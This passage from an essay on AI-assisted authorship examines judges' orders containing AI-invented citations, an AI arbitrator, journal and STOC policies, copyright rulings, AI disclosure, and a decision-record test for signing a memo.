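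Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion allowing a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to continue. The company's lawyers said the opinion included quotations that weren't in the cited decisions and misstated the outcomes of some cases, according to a letter from Grassley (2025), the senator who questioned both judges. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research and that releasing the opinion was a "human error".

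| Choice | Mississippi order | CorMedix opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Using an AI tool | The clerk | The intern, against the judge's policy |
| Which names, quotations and cases to include | Apparently the tool's output, which nobody checked | Apparently the tool's output, which nobody checked |
| Releasing the draft | A mistake, by Wingate's account | A mistake, by Neals's account |
| The ruling itself | Wingate, by his own account | Neals, who later ruled the same way |

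The last row matters most to the parties and is the hardest to verify, because nobody can observe what Wingate would have decided without the invented citations. Wingate maintained that the errors didn't affect the "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment". During the appeal, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that the invented citations hadn't swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

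Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in August 2025 that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The corrected opinion shows that the result could stand without the false quotations, but it is weak evidence about how he first reached that result, because a judge who has already published one answer has reasons to keep it.

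On 22 October 2026, the appeals court reassigned the Mississippi case from Judge Wingate to another judge. It also cancelled a later injunction he had issued, partly because the majority thought he had misread Supreme Court precedents, so the ruling doesn't establish that AI errors changed the outcome. The court did not sanction him. The plaintiffs fared worse, because Mississippi can now enforce the law while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

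Grassley later argued, in *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, that blaming a clerk or an intern explains the errors but doesn't excuse the judge. Grassley is right that the judge must answer for the errors, but accepting responsibility afterwards can't supply the missing reasons. No judge could have explained why those 11 plaintiffs were in the order.

The judges chose different remedies. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. These checks should catch invented cases, but not a relevant precedent that the draft omits. Neals issued a written ban on using AI for research and drafting. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports that his earlier ban was verbal and that the intern ignored it. Some judges and law professors think courts have more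 to gain from learning to use the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that New York legislators are considering discipline for judges who use AI recklessly in decisions.

### An arbitrator who signs the AI's draft

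In the withdrawn orders, AI text reached the public by accident, but the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, has made AI drafting part of the procedure. In November 2025, it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct the summary. It then assesses the arguments and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and can change it before issuing the final award.

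The parties choose the procedure and help define what the dispute is about. The AI proposes who should win and why, and the human arbitrator has formal authority over the result. The parties can correct the summary, a safeguard that UK asylum claimants lack. But the arbitrator still starts from a finished proposal, and such proposals influence reviewers.

Mistakes may also be harder to undo than in the Mississippi case, since US courts seldom overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. An arbitrator who reads the documents and writes down a provisional result before opening the draft would have a much stronger claim to have decided the case.

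### What institutions require of authors

Medical journals have mostly dealt with the promise to answer for the work. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). The publisher Longwoods adapted its policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, from those recommendations. The policy bars AI tools from authorship because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality, and it requires authors to describe how they used AI. JAMA, a leading medical journal, goes further. RheumNow (2026) reports that JAMA's updated guidance rules out AI-generated references and tells authors not to use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters.

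Barring AI from the author list makes it clear whom to ask about a mistake, but not whether that person made the choices or could explain them. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, warns of gaps in responsibility and of AI-generated knowledge that people can't verify. A named author can accept the blame for an unverifiable result without being able to do much to defend it.

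STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also tests understanding. Its organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to write papers on important open problems without understanding them or being able to answer questions about them. For the 2027 conference, STOC therefore requires papers to have human authors who take full responsibility for them, puts the authors' names on public submissions, and limits each person to five papers. Authors must disclose substantive AI use, but not minor copy-editing.

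Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI can help with the slides and editing, but a visible human author has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Under the five-paper limit and the video requirement, someone who generates papers in bulk can submit only five and has to learn enough about each to talk for 20 minutes. Submissions still rose, from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences to 1,665 on the public list for 2027. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, so nobody can say how many papers the rules deterred. The machine learning conference ICLR has a looser limit of 20 papers for most authors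 but allows only one from each person who has never published at a major conference in the field.

Copyright depends instead on who created the expression, meaning the particular words, images or arrangement. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't generally give a user enough control to be the author of the output. A person can still claim copyright in their own material that remains visible in the output, in creative changes they make to it, and in how they select and arrange AI-generated parts. The Office had applied the same approach in 2023 to Kris Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn*. It protected the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which Kashtanova had made with the image generator Midjourney.

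The best-known court ruling concerns a simpler case, in which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named an AI system as the only author of a picture. In March 2025, a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling left open how much a person using AI must contribute to count as the author.

Copyright's test for authorship can give the opposite result from asking who made the decisions. Under that test, an officer who only rewrote the tool's sentences can have a stronger claim than one who made every choice but left the wording to the tool.

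| | Who made the choices | Who understands them | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals that follow ICMJE | Authors describe their AI use | No separate test | Human authors |
| STOC 2027 | Authors disclose substantive AI use | An author explains the paper on video | Named human authors of a public paper |
| US copyright law | A person must have made the creative choices in the expression | Not relevant | Not relevant |

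### When writers feel that a text is theirs

People's sense of authorship could be a useful guide to what they should sign if it reflected the choices they made. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers on AI-assisted writing and interviewed 15 writers about the control they wanted at each stage.

| Stage | Writers who care most about content, such as academics | Writers who care most about form, such as novelists |
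|---|---|---|
| Planning | Want to keep the ideas and goals, but accept help with organising them | Some accept prompts or settings as a starting point |
| Turning the plan into sentences | Often happy to delegate | Want close control |
| Reviewing | Welcome help with grammar and clarity | Want little help, partly because they break rules on purpose |

One interviewee, who wrote both novels and research papers, would delegate most of the writing of a paper but not the sentences of a novel. If the same pattern holds, the transport officer should mainly want to control the planning, because a memo's value lies in its content.

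Writers gave up more control when they had little time, cared less about the task, doubted their own skill or trusted the AI. It makes sense to care less about a routine email. A deadline is a worse reason to give up control, because the director who reads a rushed memo takes the signature to mean the same as it would on any other memo.

Writers felt that the work remained theirs when they could accept or reject suggestions and had the final say, but less so when the tool inserted text directly. Reza and colleagues also cite research by Lee and colleagues in which people felt more ownership when they had written a larger share of the words.

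These findings are about whether writers feel they own the work, and that feeling can be wrong. Anthropic's analysts also had the final say, but they usually followed the agent. One of the 15 writers felt complete ownership because they always found small faults in the AI's paragraphs. But a writer can find faults in the wording of every paragraph and never question the AI's choice of argument. A tool that puts its suggestions in a side panel may therefore protect writers' feeling of ownership better than their authorship.

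### Disclosure or a test of understanding

Disclosing AI use takes little effort, which makes disclosure appealing but also weak. In *On AI Disclosures*, the computer scientist Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing 42 papers for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. At least 12 were low-quality papers that relied heavily on AI. One got good scores from experts who read the polished opening pages but didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance. Another came from authors who admitted that they had never read it. Kretschmer considers the disclosure rule too vague to have been useful and reports that authors who broke it rarely faced any discipline.

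Kretschmer still supports mandatory disclosure, if it is detailed. The essay's statement names the model and lists its tasks, such as searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography. The conference FOCS offers authors a template that names the sections an AI tool materially affected. Such detail is more useful than "we used AI", but a list of tasks or sections can still leave out a judgment call. "The tool summarised the consultation responses" leaves out that the tool also proposed the extension. A better statement for the memo would be: "The tool proposed extending the trial and used the operator's passenger count. I compared both counts and wrote the recommendation."

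Even honest people can disclose only the influence they noticed and thought worth mentioning. Few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent. RheumNow also reports very low disclosure rates in medical publishing, so a paper without a disclosure statement may well have involved AI.

A test of understanding is harder to pass with a stock sentence, but it takes more time. In *The STOC Video*, the mathematician Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished video for the 2026 conference. STOC doesn't ask for polished videos in 2027, so a simple recording should take much less time. Watching all 1,665 videos in full would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members.

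The test can also fail good work and pass bad work. A nervous speaker may explain a sound proof badly. Only one author has to appear, so the test doesn't show whether the others understand the paper. Authors can prepare a script with AI and learn it, and nobody can interrupt a recording.

Live questions make this harder, but not impossible. In November 2026, a lawyer in Illinois answered nearly all of a federal judge's questions by reading a chatbot's replies from his phone (Hürriyet Daily News, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*, 2026). The judge caught him, though she might not have seen the phone if they had been on a video call. She has since barred lawyers from using AI to answer in her court (Davis, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, 2026).

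| Method | What it can reveal | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclosure | That someone used AI | One sentence | What the AI did |
| Disclosure of specific choices | Where to look more closely | A few minutes, if the author kept notes | Lies, and influence the author didn't notice |
| Recorded explanation | Whether one author can explain the work | Hours to prepare, 20 to 30 minutes to watch | Who made the choices |
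| Live questions | Whether the signer can handle an alternative they didn't prepare for | Time for at least two people | Who made the choices, and hidden help |
| Dated notes from during the work | Who proposed and chose each option | A few minutes for each choice | Whether the signer still understands it |

An organisation that has time for either live questions or dated notes, but not both, should usually choose live questions for work that has right answers, because a signer who doesn't understand the work can't notice or correct a mistake. Dated notes are more useful for judgment calls, because a signer can explain a choice well without having made it.

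### A decision record for one choice

A decision record can cover a whole recommendation or a single judgment behind it. The choice of passenger count should have its own record because it can change whether the result meets the required 300 passengers a night. The officer fills in the record while working.

| Entry | What the officer writes |
|---|---|
| Choice | Which passenger count to plan on |
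| Options | Operator's count, 360, or 320 without the festival weekends. Street survey, 320, or 280 without them |
| Who proposed what | The tool's draft used 360 and didn't mention the survey. I found the survey in the folder |
| My view before asking the tool for arguments | The survey without the festivals, about 60% sure |
| Who chose | I did, on 9 June |
| Reasons | The operator gains from a high count, and festivals aren't normal nights |
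| Best case against | The survey has a smaller sample, so 280 could be too low |
| Checks | I read both reports in full and repeated the sums |
| Effect on the memo | 280 is below the required 300, so the contract needs a way out after three months. The memo also shows the other three figures |
| What would change my mind | Ticket records, checked by someone independent, that show at least 300 on normal nights |

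The entry on who proposed what deserves the most care. If the officer had kept the tool's 360 after reading both reports, the honest entry would be "The tool proposed it and I agreed". A later reader would then know where to look if the figure turned out to be wrong, and the officer would not be admitting failure by writing it.

### A short test before signing

Before signing, the officer closes the memo and the chatbot and answers these questions aloud to a colleague:

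1. What are the main choices in this work?
2. What is the best alternative to each, and why did you reject it?
3. What would change the conclusion, and have you looked for it?

The colleague should skim the folder beforehand and suggest at least one alternative that the officer hasn't mentioned. Otherwise, the officer can pass by naming only the choices they remember making. Three or four choices are enough for a short memo, and the conversation should take about ten minutes.

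An officer who had only changed two words in the original June memo would probably fail at the first question, because they could name the recommendation but not the choice between two passenger counts. After the full review, the same officer could answer, "I based the plan on the survey without the festival weekends. The best alternative is the operator's count, which has a larger sample, but the operator gains from a high figure. Independently checked ticket records could change my mind, and I've asked for them, but they don't exist yet."

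The director doesn't need to know every choice, but should be able to name the ones that could reverse the recommendation and say who made them. If the director can't, the officer should explain them before the director signs.

A signer who fails the test can go back to the evidence or vouch for less of the work. The officer could write under the memo: "I checked the sums and the citations. The tool chose the passenger count, and I haven't compared it with the street survey." The director might send the memo back, but would at least know what still has to be decided. A judge can't sign a ruling with a note like this and has to return to the case file, because the parties are entitled to the judge's own decision.
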